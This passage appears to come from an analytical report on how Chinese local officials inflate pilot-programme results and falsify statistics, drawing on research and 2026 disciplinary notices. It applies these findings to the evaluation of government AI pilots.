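If the gain from an inflated report is B = 10 and the penalty for being caught is P = 40, an official benefits from inflating only when the chance of discovery is below a threshold of 10/50, or 20%. If superiors discover one inflated report in ten, the expected net gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so the official inflates. If they discover three in ten, it is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the official reports honestly. Doubling the penalty to 80 lowers the threshold to about 11%, and so does halving the gain to 5. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured B or P for an AI pilot.

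The starting assumption that an honest report does the official no harm is too generous, because Heffer and Schubert found that officials risk punishment for missing a pilot's targets. If reporting failure honestly brings a loss of H, the threshold becomes (B + H)/(B + P). With H = 10, it doubles to 40%. Superiors who punish failure therefore have to catch a much larger share of inflated reports to get the same honesty, while rewarding honesty would lower the threshold.

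The chance of discovery also depends on how the official inflates the results. An auditor can detect an invented figure, but leaving the failed comparison out of the yearly summary breaks no rule, so both q and P are close to zero and nearly any gain makes the omission worthwhile.

*Career Incentives and GDP Falsification* (Ni and Jiang, 2024) gives a fuller model of the same choice, in which officials decide both how hard to work and how much to falsify. A young official who wins promotion enjoys it for two periods and an old one for only one, but a young official who fails can try again. Winning early is therefore worth (2 − p)V more than failing, where V is the value of one period in the higher post and p is the chance of succeeding later. If p is one half, a young official has 1.5 times as much to gain as an old one. In the example above, this would raise B to 15 and the threshold to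 about 27%.

That step assumes that the young official has no more to lose than the older one. But an official dismissed at 40 loses more years of career than one dismissed at 56, and if P also grows by half, the threshold returns to 20%. Ni and Jiang's data on 287 Chinese cities show less falsification under younger leaders, which they attribute to these leaders finding it easier to produce real growth.

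The simple condition leaves out a good deal:

- Conscience. Some officials will not mislead a ministry about a system that wrongly accuses benefit claimants, even if nobody would find out.
- Superiors who share the gain. A province that backed the pilot has little reason to punish the official who hid its failure.
- Short postings. When the failure appears after the mayor has left, the chance of discovery during the years that matter is low.
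- Degree. Officials can inflate a little or a lot, and a larger exaggeration is usually easier to detect.
- Ignorance. An official whose pilot had no comparison group may sincerely believe that it worked, and no penalty deters a sincere mistake.

Conscience makes reports more honest than the condition predicts. The other omissions mostly make them less reliable.

### How cities score AI work in 2025 and 2026

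Public score sheets that give AI pilots a stated number of points are hard to find. Su and Tao note that few local governments publish how they score their leaders. Cities do publish targets, which show what their leaders will have to account for.

The common source is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which set the goal of 90% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Its Chinese text also calls for over 70% by 2027. Chongqing's "AI+" action plan of December 2025 brought the 70% target forward to 2026 and added a target of over 80% for 2027. Chinese officials call this growth of targets down the levels of government *cengceng jiama*, or "adding weight at each layer". If a Chongqing district finds in 2027 that its AI agents are not helping residents, it will have to report this while the city is trying to reach 80%.

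Other recent plans set the same kinds of target as the Chongqing and Nanjing zone plans. Dongguan's "AI+" city plan of July 2026 sets targets of 800 firms, 300 benchmark scenarios and an industry of 100 billion yuan by 2028. Chongqing's AI plan for 2026–2030 sets a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core "intelligent economy". Nanyang, in Henan province, published a task ledger in February 2026 that lists a deadline and the responsible offices for each task.

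Provincial leaders describe success in similar terms. *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向* (Huanqiu 环球网, 2026) lists AI achievements from the local government meetings at the start of the year. Beijing had the most registered AI models in the country, Zhejiang's core AI industry had taken in about 680 billion yuan, and Guangdong had 147 specialised AI firms with a national "little giant" title.

Some assessments now cover officials' own use of AI. Cover News reported that in August 2026 a team from Renmin University published a guide to evaluating the AI literacy of public employees in Qiandongnan, a prefecture in Guizhou. The guide measures people's skills, and an official with strong AI skills could still run a useless pilot, though they might notice the problem sooner.

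Criticism also comes from within the system. In a 2026 article summarised by *China Education Daily*, the scholar Wang Shao warned that officials who misuse digital technology in pursuit of achievements can damage public trust, and that relying on it carelessly can lead to empty formalism and poor decisions. Wang wants public satisfaction to decide where officials use the technology. This would at least involve the residents on whom a city tests its AI, but a survey of satisfied users would miss a person whose payment a fraud model had wrongly stopped.

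Meanwhile, the evaluation system, which People's Daily calls the "baton" of cadre management, is shrinking. The newspaper's report *甘肃持续优化干部考核评价体系* (2026) describes how Gansu province cut its assessments of cities from 69 in 2024 to 11, and their detailed indicators from 2,556 to 451. Having fewer indicators reduces officials' paperwork, but it gives each remaining one more influence and makes anything left off the list easier to neglect. In Lanzhou New Area, a development zone in the province, the organisation department gave growth and attracting investment more prominence and some social indicators less weight.

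Gansu's revised development index, cut from 92 indicators to 57, is meant to cover "latent" achievements as well as visible ones. The newspaper does not mention an indicator for AI. In principle, though, a city could claim a latent achievement for a trial that stopped the province from buying a bad system, if its assessors agreed to count the money saved.

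## How site selection and extra effort inflate results without a false number

Officials who want a pilot to succeed can inflate its results without misreporting any figures, by choosing a favourable site or putting in extra effort.

The main evidence on how often this happens comes from Wang and Yang's study of 633 pilots that began between 1980 and 2020. Their 2025 journal article reports both favourable site selection and extra effort that was not repeated. It also finds that the central government did not fully account for either when it interpreted the results. The detailed figures come from the 2021 working paper.

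### Which places get the pilots

The National Development and Reform Commission wants pilot sites to be "fairly representative", because a pilot should inform national policy and not solve one place's problems. To test whether ministries followed this principle, Wang and Yang took each pilot in turn. They compared the sites' GDP per person in the year before the pilot with that of places at the same level of government that did not take part. They then divided the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would often produce:

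t = (average of the sites − average of the other places) / standard error of the gap

Suppose ten pilot cities average 60,000 yuan per person, ninety other cities average 50,000, and the standard error of the difference is 4,000. The t-statistic is then 2.5, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If t were near zero, the pilot cities would be about as rich as the others.

If ministries chose sites at random, roughly half of all pilots would have richer sites than average, and the test would flag about 10% of pilots as unrepresentative. The actual shares were 80.7% and 50.5%. The 80% figure, which other scholars often cite, therefore includes many pilots in which the gap could be due to chance.

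The test was also lenient. For city and county pilots it compared sites only with places in the same province, so a ministry's preference for rich provinces did not count. Wang and Yang found the same pattern when they used population or government revenue instead of GDP per person, and when they left out Beijing, Shanghai and the other two cities that rank as provinces. The preference for richer places weakened modestly over the four decades. It was much stronger in some kinds of pilot than in others:

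| Kind of national pilot | Number | Average t | Share with no significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 594 | 2.70 | 48.2% |
| Sites are provinces | 198 | 1.11 | 72.1% |
| Sites are cities | 260 | 4.30 | 28.9% |
| Sites are counties | 136 | 1.55 | 57.0% |
| Industry and information technology | 27 | 4.00 | 40.0% |
| Market supervision | 77 | 3.22 | 32.8% |
| Centre assigns the sites | 324 | 2.53 | 61.4% |
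| Places can volunteer | 270 | 3.01 | 36.3% |

### Ambitious leaders and well-connected provinces

Volunteering skews pilot sites towards cities whose leaders have better promotion prospects. Wang and Yang estimated each city leader's chance of promotion from age and rank on taking office. Cities whose leader had a chance 10 percentage points higher joined about 0.13 more pilots a year, compared with an average of about one. This estimate is only marginally statistically significant. But the previous leader's prospects made no difference, as one would expect if the current leader's ambition was the cause. Almost all of the effect came from ministries whose local offices answer to the local government, where a city leader can claim the credit.

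Sites assigned by the centre are closer to the average in income than volunteer sites, but assignment gives ministers more room for favouritism. When a new minister had previously worked full-time in a province, that province received 28.8% more of the ministry's pilots, and this happened almost only where the ministry assigned the sites. A minister may have good reasons to choose a familiar province, such as knowing which officials there are competent, but the ministry then receives its results from people with ties to the minister.

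Cities that had seen more protests in the previous year were also less likely to get a pilot. If residents there are quicker to object, the ministry misses some of the places where it would be most likely to learn that a measure is unpopular.

Wang and Yang estimate that career incentives and patronage explain nearly half of the preference for richer places. Richer cities were more likely to take part in pilots run by cities, and this advantage shrank by 42% to 57% once Wang and Yang accounted for these factors. The rest of the preference could have more respectable causes, such as a ministry's wish for competent administrators.

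### What officials add while the ministry is watching

Strategic effort is the extra money and attention that officials give a pilot during the trial. Wang and Yang measured the money. For a county in an agricultural pilot, for example, they compared its agricultural spending with its other spending, with agricultural spending in counties outside the pilot, and with earlier years. Each additional pilot raised spending in its field by about 5%, and by more when local leaders had stronger career incentives.

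Counties that adopted the policy when it became national did not raise their spending in the field, whatever their leaders' career prospects, which suggests that the extra 5% was not simply the cost of running the policy. Some of these counties may have been too poor to spend more, but they still received the policy without the money that had supported it in the pilot.

These budget data cover 1993 to 2006 and divide spending into only six broad fields. They also miss effort that costs little, such as a weekly meeting chaired by the mayor or the transfer of a department's best staff. The 5% figure therefore probably understates total effort.

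Leaders with stronger career incentives also wrote pilot plans that differed more from those of earlier sites. Wang and Yang treat this as a sign of effort, because an unusual plan may win recognition as a model. These differences also make results harder to compare, since cities with different versions of a measure are not testing the same thing.

A successful pilot brings a considerable career reward that a failed one does not. Officials who took part in a pilot that became national policy were 22.3% more likely to be promoted. About 37% of the local politicians in the sample won promotion, so this relative increase amounts to roughly 8 percentage points, or 9 to 10 in the regressions in the paper's appendix. The pilot may not have caused the promotion, because an able or well-connected official may be more likely both to join a successful pilot and to be promoted. The figure may also be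 out of date. Luo and colleagues, who traced 115,679 policies, find that since 2013 the system has stopped rewarding innovation from below. An official who carries out a pilot launched by the central government could still gain from it.

### How the centre reads the results

A ministry that knew its sites were rich and their officials unusually motivated could adjust the results downward. Wang and Yang looked for evidence of such adjustments by finding events unrelated to the policy that improved a site's results.

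Chinese counties earn money when they convert farmland for building, and the amount depends partly on national interest rates and how much of their land is too steep to develop. In their first case, Wang and Yang combined these two factors to isolate windfalls that no pilot could have caused. When a pilot county's land revenue doubled because of such a windfall, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

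They also examined changes of local leader during a pilot. When the new Party secretary's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the old one's, the policy became 7.1 percentage points more likely to go national. Changes of leader before the pilot had no such effect. Neither a lucky land sale nor an ambitious new secretary makes a policy better suited to the rest of the country, so the ministries appear to have credited the policy with results that came from local circumstances.

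These estimates are probably less precise than they look, because the analysis counts each site as a separate observation even though all the sites in a pilot share one outcome, the national decision.

Pilots with unrepresentative sites were also more likely to become national policy, by a little over 20 percentage points. The link was strongest for policies without a roll-out timetable. The central government had the most to learn from these pilots, and their sites were also less representative on average.

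The reform that gave counties more control over their budgets shows how testing a policy in rich places can hide its harms. In the first two years, its sites were much richer than other counties (t = 9.1), but by 2007 it had moved on to poorer ones (t = −6.2). Richer counties gained from the reform, while growth in poorer ones suffered. Wang and Yang project that extending it to the whole country would have had a net effect of zero, with gains in some counties offset by losses in others. If the ministry had stopped after the first two years, it would have seen mostly gains. The later waves included the counties that lost, and the centre never made the reform national. Nobody has shown that the bad results caused that decision, but without those waves the centre would have had little evidence of the harm.

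### How much of the effect survives

Wang and Yang also compared a policy's effect on economic growth at the pilot sites with its effect in the remaining places after national roll-out. The effect shrank by 74%. When they accounted for how the sites were selected and the strength of local leaders' career incentives, it shrank by 85%.

Suppose a measure produces a benefit of 10 in each pilot city and costs 4. The ministry sees a net gain of 6 and adopts the measure nationally. If the benefit shrinks by 74% elsewhere, it falls to 2.6 and each new city loses 1.4. If it shrinks by 85%, it falls to 1.5 and each new city loses 2.5. Over 300 cities, the losses total 420 or 750, although every pilot report was accurate. To break even nationally, the measure would have needed a pilot benefit of about 15 in the first case and 27 in the second.

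Site selection and effort do not explain all of the 74% shrinkage. If they did, it should have become smaller once Wang and Yang allowed for them, but it grew. They say the figure may also reflect unobserved differences in how places carried out the policy, and that site selection and effort are hard to separate because richer places tend to have more ambitious leaders. Luck probably contributes too. Ministries adopt the pilots that did best, and some did best because of a good harvest or a new factory that will not recur elsewhere, so there would be some shrinkage even if the sites were perfectly representative.

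Growth is also a poor measure of many policies. The largest group of pilots, 80 of the 594, concerned resources, energy and the environment, and a rule against pollution can succeed while slowing growth. Another pilot set up care for children whose parents had left to work in the cities, and the next year's GDP would be a poor measure of its success. The 74% figure therefore describes only how much effects on growth shrank, and doesn't mean that every pilot loses three-quarters of its benefit. Local GDP figures also come from officials who are judged partly on them.

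The evidence that places resembling the pilot sites gained more is stronger for similarity in wealth than in leaders' career incentives. After roll-out, places one standard deviation less similar to the sites in wealth and public finances grew 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more slowly, compared with average growth of about 8%. Similarity in career incentives also seemed to matter, but this effect disappeared once Wang and Yang accounted for differences between the policies.

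### Did the ministries want rich sites?

A ministry might choose rich places on purpose, because if a weak local office cannot operate a measure, the ministry learns almost nothing about the measure from the trial. Zhu Chenlang and Chen Shuisheng (2025), in *政务服务改革的试点选择逻辑及其变迁*, a study of public service pilots, describe the dilemma. Strong sites can bear the costs and risks of reform, but success there is weaker evidence that the measure will work elsewhere.

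Jiang Linxiu and Li Quan (2025) found deliberate selection in two programmes close to AI pilots. In *试验类型对试点选择模式的异质性影响*, they compared cities in China's intellectual property and "innovative city" pilots with cities outside them to find combinations of traits that led to selection. These combinations account for just under half of the pilot cities. In the innovative city programme, every combination included a strong economy, strong innovation capacity and experience of earlier national pilots. The intellectual property programme also had a route for stable cities with no earlier pilots. Jiang and Li conclude that the pursuit of success is common to both programmes.

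Wang and Yang considered several such explanations and rejected them, with varying success:

- Showcases. If ministries chose rich sites to show off policies they had already decided on, pilots with a roll-out timetable should have the richest sites. Their average t was lower, at 2.12 against 2.95 for the rest. But the share of pilots with no significant gap was almost the same in both groups, so this evidence is weaker than the averages suggest.
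- Capable testers. If ministries needed skilled administrators, complex pilots involving several ministries should have richer sites. The text of the working paper says the opposite, giving an average t of 2.84 for single-ministry pilots and 2.65 for complex ones. Its summary table has these two numbers the other way round, and also shows fewer complex pilots with representative sites. If the table is right, the evidence supports the capable-tester explanation.
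- Policies meant for rich places. If that were the reason, policies that have to be uniform across the country should have ordinary sites. Market supervision is one such field, and its sites were more unusual than those in agriculture, where policy can vary by region.

Wang and Yang also simulated a sensible government that balances the benefit it expects from a policy against the need to convince people who doubt it. They used data from three pilots, on business law enforcement, care for children left behind by migrant parents, and tax codes. Even when the simulated government cared only about its own expected benefit, fewer than 5% of the best designs had a t above 1 and none exceeded 2.6, while the average t for real national pilots was 2.70. Letting richer counties produce better information, or letting counties join only if they would benefit, raised the simulated t only slightly.

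The simulation is good evidence that piloting in rich sites is not the best way to learn about a policy. It cannot rule out motives outside the model, such as training officials for later reforms or avoiding an embarrassing failure, which might reasonably lead a ministry to accept unusual sites.

Whatever the motive, a ministry that remembered why it chose its sites would not treat their results as typical. The land windfalls suggest that ministries did not correct enough. But a windfall may also make a pilot more impressive, which may help a ministry win over opponents even if the ministry itself is not fooled. The data cannot distinguish a ministry that misjudges a pilot from one that uses it to persuade. Either way, the poorer places receive a policy that works less well for them than the pilot suggested.

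### Shrinkage outside China

Results can shrink even where the Communist Party does not decide promotions. Wang and Yang compare their findings with two American studies. The economist Hunt Allcott (2015) found site selection bias in energy conservation programmes run by the company Opower, where results at the early sites overstated how well the programmes would work at later ones. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) studied "nudge units", teams that use small changes in wording or procedure to influence behaviour. The two found smaller effects at scale, which Wang and Yang attribute to changes in the measure, the institutions and the details of delivery.

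Randomly assigning people within each site does not remove this kind of bias, because it does not affect how the sites were chosen. Choosing them by lot would deal with that part of the problem.

Site selection does not always lead to shrinkage either. Wang and Yang cite research that found limited positive selection among the American states that lead in policy innovation, and limited site selection bias in trials of cash transfers and microcredit by the Jameel Poverty Action Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action. The size of the problem seems to depend on who picks the sites and what they gain from a good result.

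### What carries over to AI pilots

AI pilots closely resemble the kinds of pilot with the least representative sites. Most take place in cities, and the industry ministry runs one of the main programmes. A trial of a rule for online platforms would be closest to market supervision, where only a third of pilots had sites that did not differ significantly from other places. The science ministry's AI zones are even more selective, because a city needs a large AI industry to qualify. Cities also have to apply, so ambitious leaders can put theirs forward, as in Wang and Yang's volunteer pilots.

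The size of the shrinkage is much less certain. Only 27 of the national pilots in the data concerned industry and information technology, and the spending data end more than a decade before the first AI zone. Estimates of how far an AI pilot's results shrink at national roll-out are hard to find, so a ministry should not simply cut a city's reported gain by 74%.

The fraud model's results would probably shrink somewhat outside the pilot. A rich pilot city may have ten years of digital benefit records and the supplier's engineers next door, while a poorer county may keep some records on paper and have one technician for the whole government. The model would then have less data to work with, and fewer people would notice its errors. It could also do more harm there, because a county with few caseworkers would take longer to restore payments that the model had wrongly stopped.

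Unlike an ordinary policy, an AI system can improve during its pilot, so the results may understate how well it will work in the rest of the country. Suppliers keep improving their models, and the average pilot lasts more than two years. A ministry that waits for the pilot to end may therefore be deciding on a system that no city has tested.

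## How and when local officials falsify statistics

Some officials go further than choosing a good site or working harder, and falsify statistics. Falsified statistics are figures that officials or firms knowingly misreport to higher levels of government. *Juking the Stats?* (Wallace 2014) describes how local officials over-reported the grain harvest to please their superiors during Mao's Great Leap Forward. The central government based its usual share of the grain on these inflated figures. Together with other policies of the time, this caused a famine that killed about thirty million people.

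Most research on falsification since then concerns economic figures, especially GDP. These figures matter to careers, and researchers can compare them with records that officials have less reason to alter.

### Detecting false figures without a confession

Wallace compared GDP figures with electricity figures. Superiors judge leaders by GDP growth, while few people pay attention to electricity use. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, reasoned similarly. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007, he called GDP figures "man-made" and judged the economy of Liaoning province by its electricity use, rail cargo and bank loans.

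For each province and year, Wallace subtracted the growth of electricity consumption from the reported growth of GDP. This difference can be high without falsification, for example when a province shifts from steelmaking to services, so Wallace checked whether it rose in years when a province changed its Party secretary or governor. Across 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, it was about one percentage point higher in those years. In quarterly data, the rise was sometimes more than 1.5 points, enough to turn a middling growth rate of 10% into one of the highest in the country.

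Real changes in the economy could produce the same pattern, for example if outgoing leaders encouraged activity that uses little power. Wallace still found the effect after accounting for services and construction. Zeng and Zhou also object that the method assumes GDP and electricity use grow at the same rate. Suppose GDP actually grows 0.6% for every 1% growth in electricity use. If electricity growth slows from 10% to 5%, GDP growth slows from 6% to 3%, and GDP growth minus electricity growth rises from −4 to −2 percentage points. A real slowdown in a year of leadership change would look like falsification.

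Chen, Qiao and Zhu (2021), in *Chasing or cheating?*, estimated how far counties exaggerated GDP by using satellite images of light at night, which local officials cannot edit. They studied the changes of county leaders around the local Party congresses of 2006 and 2007. Officials early in their terms, who could expect a better chance of promotion, exaggerated more than those later in theirs. Officials exaggerated less where superiors or residents held them more strictly to account. Zeng and Zhou criticise the measure because it estimates "real" GDP partly from the official figure, so some of the falsification carries over into the estimate. They add that almost every local leader wants promotion, which makes it hard to find a comparison group without that incentive.

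Zeng and Zhou's solution was to compare mayors just below the age limit for promotion with mayors just above it, who are otherwise much alike. They fitted the same equation to reported GDP growth and to growth in night-time light:

growth = α + β × (1 if the mayor is 57 or younger, otherwise 0) + age trend + allowances for city and year

From 2003 to 2013, reported GDP growth was 3.4 percentage points higher in cities whose mayors were just below the age limit for promotion than in cities whose mayors were just above it. Growth in night-time light was only 0.5 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Electricity use, the number of new firms, factory productivity and government spending did not jump at the limit either. Zeng and Zhou conclude that mayors with a last chance of promotion inflated reported growth by 2.5 to 3 points.

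The 3.4-point estimate depends on only 295 yearly observations from 115 cities, and the margin of error for light allows for a real gain of nearly 2 points. The estimate also describes mayors close to retirement, who may behave differently from younger mayors. But light does seem sensitive enough to detect real changes in growth. In 2005 the government tightened a rule on sulphur pollution, which slowed growth in the affected cities by about 1.5 points, and the slowdown was visible in both GDP and light.

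Tax records provide another check. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) estimates output in manufacturing, retailing and wholesale trade from the value-added tax that firms paid. It also uses local indicators that officials are less likely to manipulate. It concludes that the economy grew about 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly between 2010 and 2016 than the official figures show. For example, six years of growth at 6.2% a year rather than 8% would make an economy 43% larger instead of 59%.

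Tax data can also be wrong, because some local governments have inflated their fiscal revenue. The true overstatement of growth would be larger than 1.8 points if false receipts entered the data, and smaller if firms became better at avoiding the tax.

Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found signs of falsification in the reported numbers alone. From 2004 the central government gave each province ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and officials whose province exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance of promotion. Suppose a ceiling is 300 deaths. If provinces report honestly, totals of 301 to 305 should be about as common as totals of 296 to 300, because even careful officials cannot stop accidents at exactly 300. For every kind of death, however, totals just above the ceiling were much rarer than totals just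 below it, which suggests manipulation.

This method detects falsification only when the reported total is near the ceiling, and it does not reveal the true number of deaths. A province that hid a hundred deaths and reported a total far below its ceiling would look honest. The method would still suit some AI targets. If many cities reported in 2027 that 70% or 71% of users had adopted AI agents, and almost none reported 68% or 69%, the ministry would have reason to doubt the figures.

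### When officials falsify

Several of these studies link falsification to promotion, but their findings differ on when in a leader's term it peaks. Chen, Qiao and Zhu found more falsification early in county leaders' terms. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* reports that exaggeration grows through a city leader's first term and is greatest in the last year of that term. Wallace's provincial data fit the second pattern, since the difference between GDP growth and electricity growth was nearly 2.5 points lower in the year after a change of leader than in the year of the change. Zeng and Zhou also found that new mayors tended to report lower growth in their first year if their predecessors had strong career incentives.

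The results are compatible if officials exaggerate when they think a decision about them is near and could go their way, and if this happens at different times for county leaders and mayors. Nobody has tested this directly.

Exaggeration is also hard to stop. Suppose a city produced 100 last year and 105 this year, but reports 110 for this year. If output grows another 5% next year, to about 110, an honest report would show almost no growth. To show 5% growth, the city would have to report 115.5, which is slightly further from the truth than this year's figure. A new leader can correct the figures and blame the predecessor, but the leader who began exaggerating cannot.

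The figures that officials falsify change with the targets. After 2013 the Party gave GDP less weight in promotions. Promotion rates still fell sharply at the age limit, from 53% for mayors aged 57 to 11% for those aged 58, but Zeng and Zhou no longer found a jump in reported GDP growth. Their estimate is imprecise and does not rule out a jump of up to about 2.6 percentage points, but it supports their explanation that officials have little reason to inflate a figure that no longer helps them win promotion.

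Comparison with rivals adds to the pressure, and the study of cities reports that competing leaders reinforce each other's exaggeration. The pressure also reaches firms. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found in *GDP growth and earnings management* that firms were more likely to inflate their revenue in provinces whose growth lagged behind the national rate or the average of neighbouring provinces. These firms also overproduced and delayed admitting losses on their assets. Local governments may not be responsible for all of this, because firms in a weak economy have their own reasons to flatter their accounts. But overproduction can do harm beyond the statistics, because firms use materials and labour to make goods that nobody has ordered.

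### What the figures still reveal

The evidence suggests that China's local growth figures contain some real information even when officials falsify them. Reported GDP growth responded to the sulphur rule where the rule applied. During the global financial crisis, cities that relied more on foreign investment reported slower growth than others, and their night-time light also grew more slowly. However, cities' average reported growth stayed the same during the crisis, while national GDP growth and light both weakened. The local reports therefore showed which cities suffered most but hid the general slowdown. Similarly, a ministry reading pilot reports might trust the ranking of sites more than the size of the reported gains, if all sites exaggerate to a similar degree.

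The central government has long known about the problem and does not simply add up provincial figures, but accounts of what it does instead vary. Zeng and Zhou describe the national figure as an independent calculation by the National Bureau of Statistics. According to NBER Digest's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate* (2019), a summary of the tax study, the bureau starts from local data and adjusts them because it has no power to control local governments. From 2003 to 2016, the sum of provincial GDP exceeded national GDP by 5% to 6%. Singapore Management University gives a smaller gap of 3.7% for 2016.

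The tax study suggests that the bureau's corrections were roughly right until 2008, but that local exaggeration then grew while the bureau kept applying the same correction. If provinces go from overstating output by 5% to overstating it by 10%, a bureau that still removes 5% leaves about half of the exaggeration in place. A ministry that discounted every city's AI results by a fixed percentage would make the same mistake once the pressure on cities increased.

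Some economists doubt that national growth is overstated at all. *China's GDP growth may be understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2020) also uses night-time light, so satellite data alone have not settled the argument about national growth. The evidence of local falsification is stronger, partly because it includes confessions.

### The admissions of 2017 and 2018

In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that the province had inflated its fiscal revenue and GDP by at least 20% between 2011 and 2014, Zeng and Zhou write. Caixin Global's *Fudged Numbers Revealed as Officials' Performance Redefined* reports two downward revisions made about a year later. The government of Inner Mongolia said that its 2016 industrial output, measured as value added, was 290 billion yuan (about $46 billion) lower than it had reported, a cut of 40%. Binhai New Area, a development zone in Tianjin,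 cut its reported 2016 GDP by a third. Falsification does not explain all of Binhai's cut, because the new figure also left out some activity of companies registered there but working elsewhere.

These admissions are roughly in line with the research. If a city's economy grows by 8% a year and its officials report 11%, reported output will be about 31% too high after ten years.

The officials confessed partly because they were under pressure from the Party's discipline inspectors and feared that a coming economic census and changes to the collection of statistics would expose them. Some also stood to gain by blaming a predecessor, as the governor of Inner Mongolia did for false revenue figures, or by lowering the starting point so that later growth would be easier to achieve. Jiang Chao, an analyst at Haitong Securities, said that the places exaggerating their data had often relied too heavily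 on investment and borrowing and could no longer keep up rapid growth. The confessions may therefore come mostly from places whose economies were in trouble, and they do not show how common falsification was elsewhere.

### The central notices of 2026

Officials have continued to falsify figures, although the Party's disciplinary rules have named statistical falsification as an offence since December 2023. In 2026 the office in charge of the Party's campaign against "formalism" (box-ticking and work done for show) published a series of notices naming offenders, jointly with the general office of the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party's anti-corruption body.

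A January notice criticised Henan province for false figures on investment from other provinces, and an April notice criticised Nanjing over its foreign trade data. The July notice, published by Xinhua as *中央层面整治形式主义为基层减负专项工作机制办公室 中央纪委办公厅公开通报3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题* (2026), covered two cities in Fujian. A November notice, which Xinhua published under the same title, covered the city of Cangzhou in Hebei and a branch of the state postal company.

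| Place | Target | How officials or firms met it | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changtai district, Zhangzhou | Industrial output | Firms that had half stopped production had to report at least as much as a year earlier | A misstatement rate of 28.28%, January to May 2026 |
| Suning county, Cangzhou | Investment from other provinces | Local firms took on token shareholders from outside the province | 17 sham projects, 2025 to August 2026 |
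| Qing county, Cangzhou | Online sales | Officials told firms to inflate sales and made up payment records for them | Sales overstated more than threefold, January to August 2026 |
| Some districts of Nanjing | Foreign trade | Districts "bought" export data from other places | No total published |
| China Post, Heilongjiang | Delivery revenue | Branches gave customers discounts but recorded the full price | 87.72 million yuan of false revenue, 2024 to August 2026 |

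Investigators did not explain how they calculated the 28.28% rate for Changtai. If it is a share of reported output, more than a quarter of that output did not exist. If it is a share of true output, firms reported about 128 yuan for every 100 they produced.

The methods were often crude. In Suning, firms brought in outside shareholders just before the assessment, some of whom paid in only 1,000 yuan (about $140) for a 0.02% stake. In Qing county, investigators checked five of the larger online sellers and found that four had exaggerated. In the Fujian cities of Zhangzhou and Nanping, some local governments delivered "guidance numbers" individually in envelopes. Others filled in firms' statistical returns themselves or forged approvals so that sham projects could enter the official records.

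### High targets, frequent rankings and no checks

Cangzhou set growth targets too high and often called counties to account for their progress. City departments scored the counties on the results without verifying them. Chinese officials call this *zhi kao bu he*, "scoring without checking", and the same phrase appears in the criticism of Nanjing. The postal company in Heilongjiang raised its targets at each level and ranked its branches every month, sometimes every day. Frequent ranking makes honesty harder, because a county that reports its true sales falls behind as soon as its neighbours start to exaggerate.

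Some superiors rewarded places that they knew had falsified statistics. The National Bureau of Statistics told Zhangzhou and Nanping that it had found falsified statistics in three of their counties and districts, but in the first half of 2026 the two cities still rated all three "excellent" for 2025. The simple model of an official deciding whether to inflate a report assumes that discovery cancels the reward and brings a penalty. Here discovery did not cancel the reward, so even a perfect audit would have changed little unless somebody acted on it.

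Zhang Yang (2026), in the People's Daily commentary *严查假数字背后的“假整改”*, blames false statistics on officials' ambitions and on assessments that focus on totals and growth rates. Zhang also describes sham corrections, in which local governments make a show of fixing the problem until the inspection ends and then carry on as before. Changtai's false output figures date from after the central authorities ordered a campaign against statistical falsification.

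Firms supply much of the false data because official statistics start with the returns they file. A firm that needs permits or subsidies from the local government has good reason to cooperate, and once it has signed a false return, it also has reason to keep quiet. Suppliers in an AI pilot are likely to be even more willing, since a good report helps them sell the system to other cities.

Reviews by several levels of government do not necessarily catch forgery. In Kundulun, a district of Baotou, officials knew that 15 housing estates already had new gas pipes. They still let companies forge a feasibility study and other papers and apply for national funding as though the work had not begun. Reviewers in the district and the city missed obvious signs of forgery, and nobody visited the site. The project won 39.08 million yuan, of which the authorities had paid out 22 million by the time of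 the notice.

Henan and Nanjing responded differently to the criticism. Xinhua reported in July that Henan had stopped collecting, scoring and ranking figures on outside investment provincewide, and had disciplined officials. Dropping the figures removes the reason to lie about them, but the province also loses whatever true information they contained. Zhecheng, a county in Henan, then checked 19 of its departments for false data and found 20 problems, including irregular figures on companies' research spending.

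Nanjing kept its trade target but began to compare firms' figures with records from customs, the tax office, the social security system and other departments. In May 2026 the tax office warned the commerce bureau about irregularities at one trading company. Departments checked whether the company had real business and employees, and the city then removed 85.12 million yuan of the company's trade from the city's statistics for the first half of the year. Xinhua reported that Nanjing had also stopped its frequent rankings. Nanjing's approach preserves the information, but it works only for activity that also appears in somebody else's records. Both accounts come from the state news agency, and it is too early to know whether the changes will last.

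### From economic targets to pilot reports

Cities have AI targets like those in the notices. Nanjing's revenue target for its AI pioneer zone depends on figures from firms, just as its trade target does. Nanjing and Baotou both have AI plans and appear in the notices, but neither is listed there for falsifying AI figures. The centre also chose these cases as warnings, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of local reports is false.

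Studies that measure false reporting in AI pilots are hard to find. The usual methods would be difficult to apply because they need an independent record and hundreds of comparable observations. There are far fewer AI pilot zones than that, and each city chose its own measures.

The case in the notices most similar to an AI pilot is a technology project at the publisher of a newspaper on traditional Chinese medicine. In 2020 the publisher spent 14.6 million yuan on a "smart media" system, although its existing systems were mostly good enough. The new system had serious security flaws and a blockchain component that had little to do with the publisher's needs, and it is no longer in use. The July notice describes the project as a waste of public money and does not mention false figures.

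Falsification may be less common in reports on whether an AI measure works, because a city can leave out a failed comparison. It could become more common if a ministry demanded results without checking them. Suppose the ministry required that fraud models wrongly stop no more than 2% of benefit payments, and ranked cities every month. A city with a rate of 3% would be in the same position as a province just above its ceiling for accidental deaths. The city's officials could improve the model, which might take a year, or record some of the wrongly stopped payments as "under review".

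## Which claims in an AI pilot report can be checked

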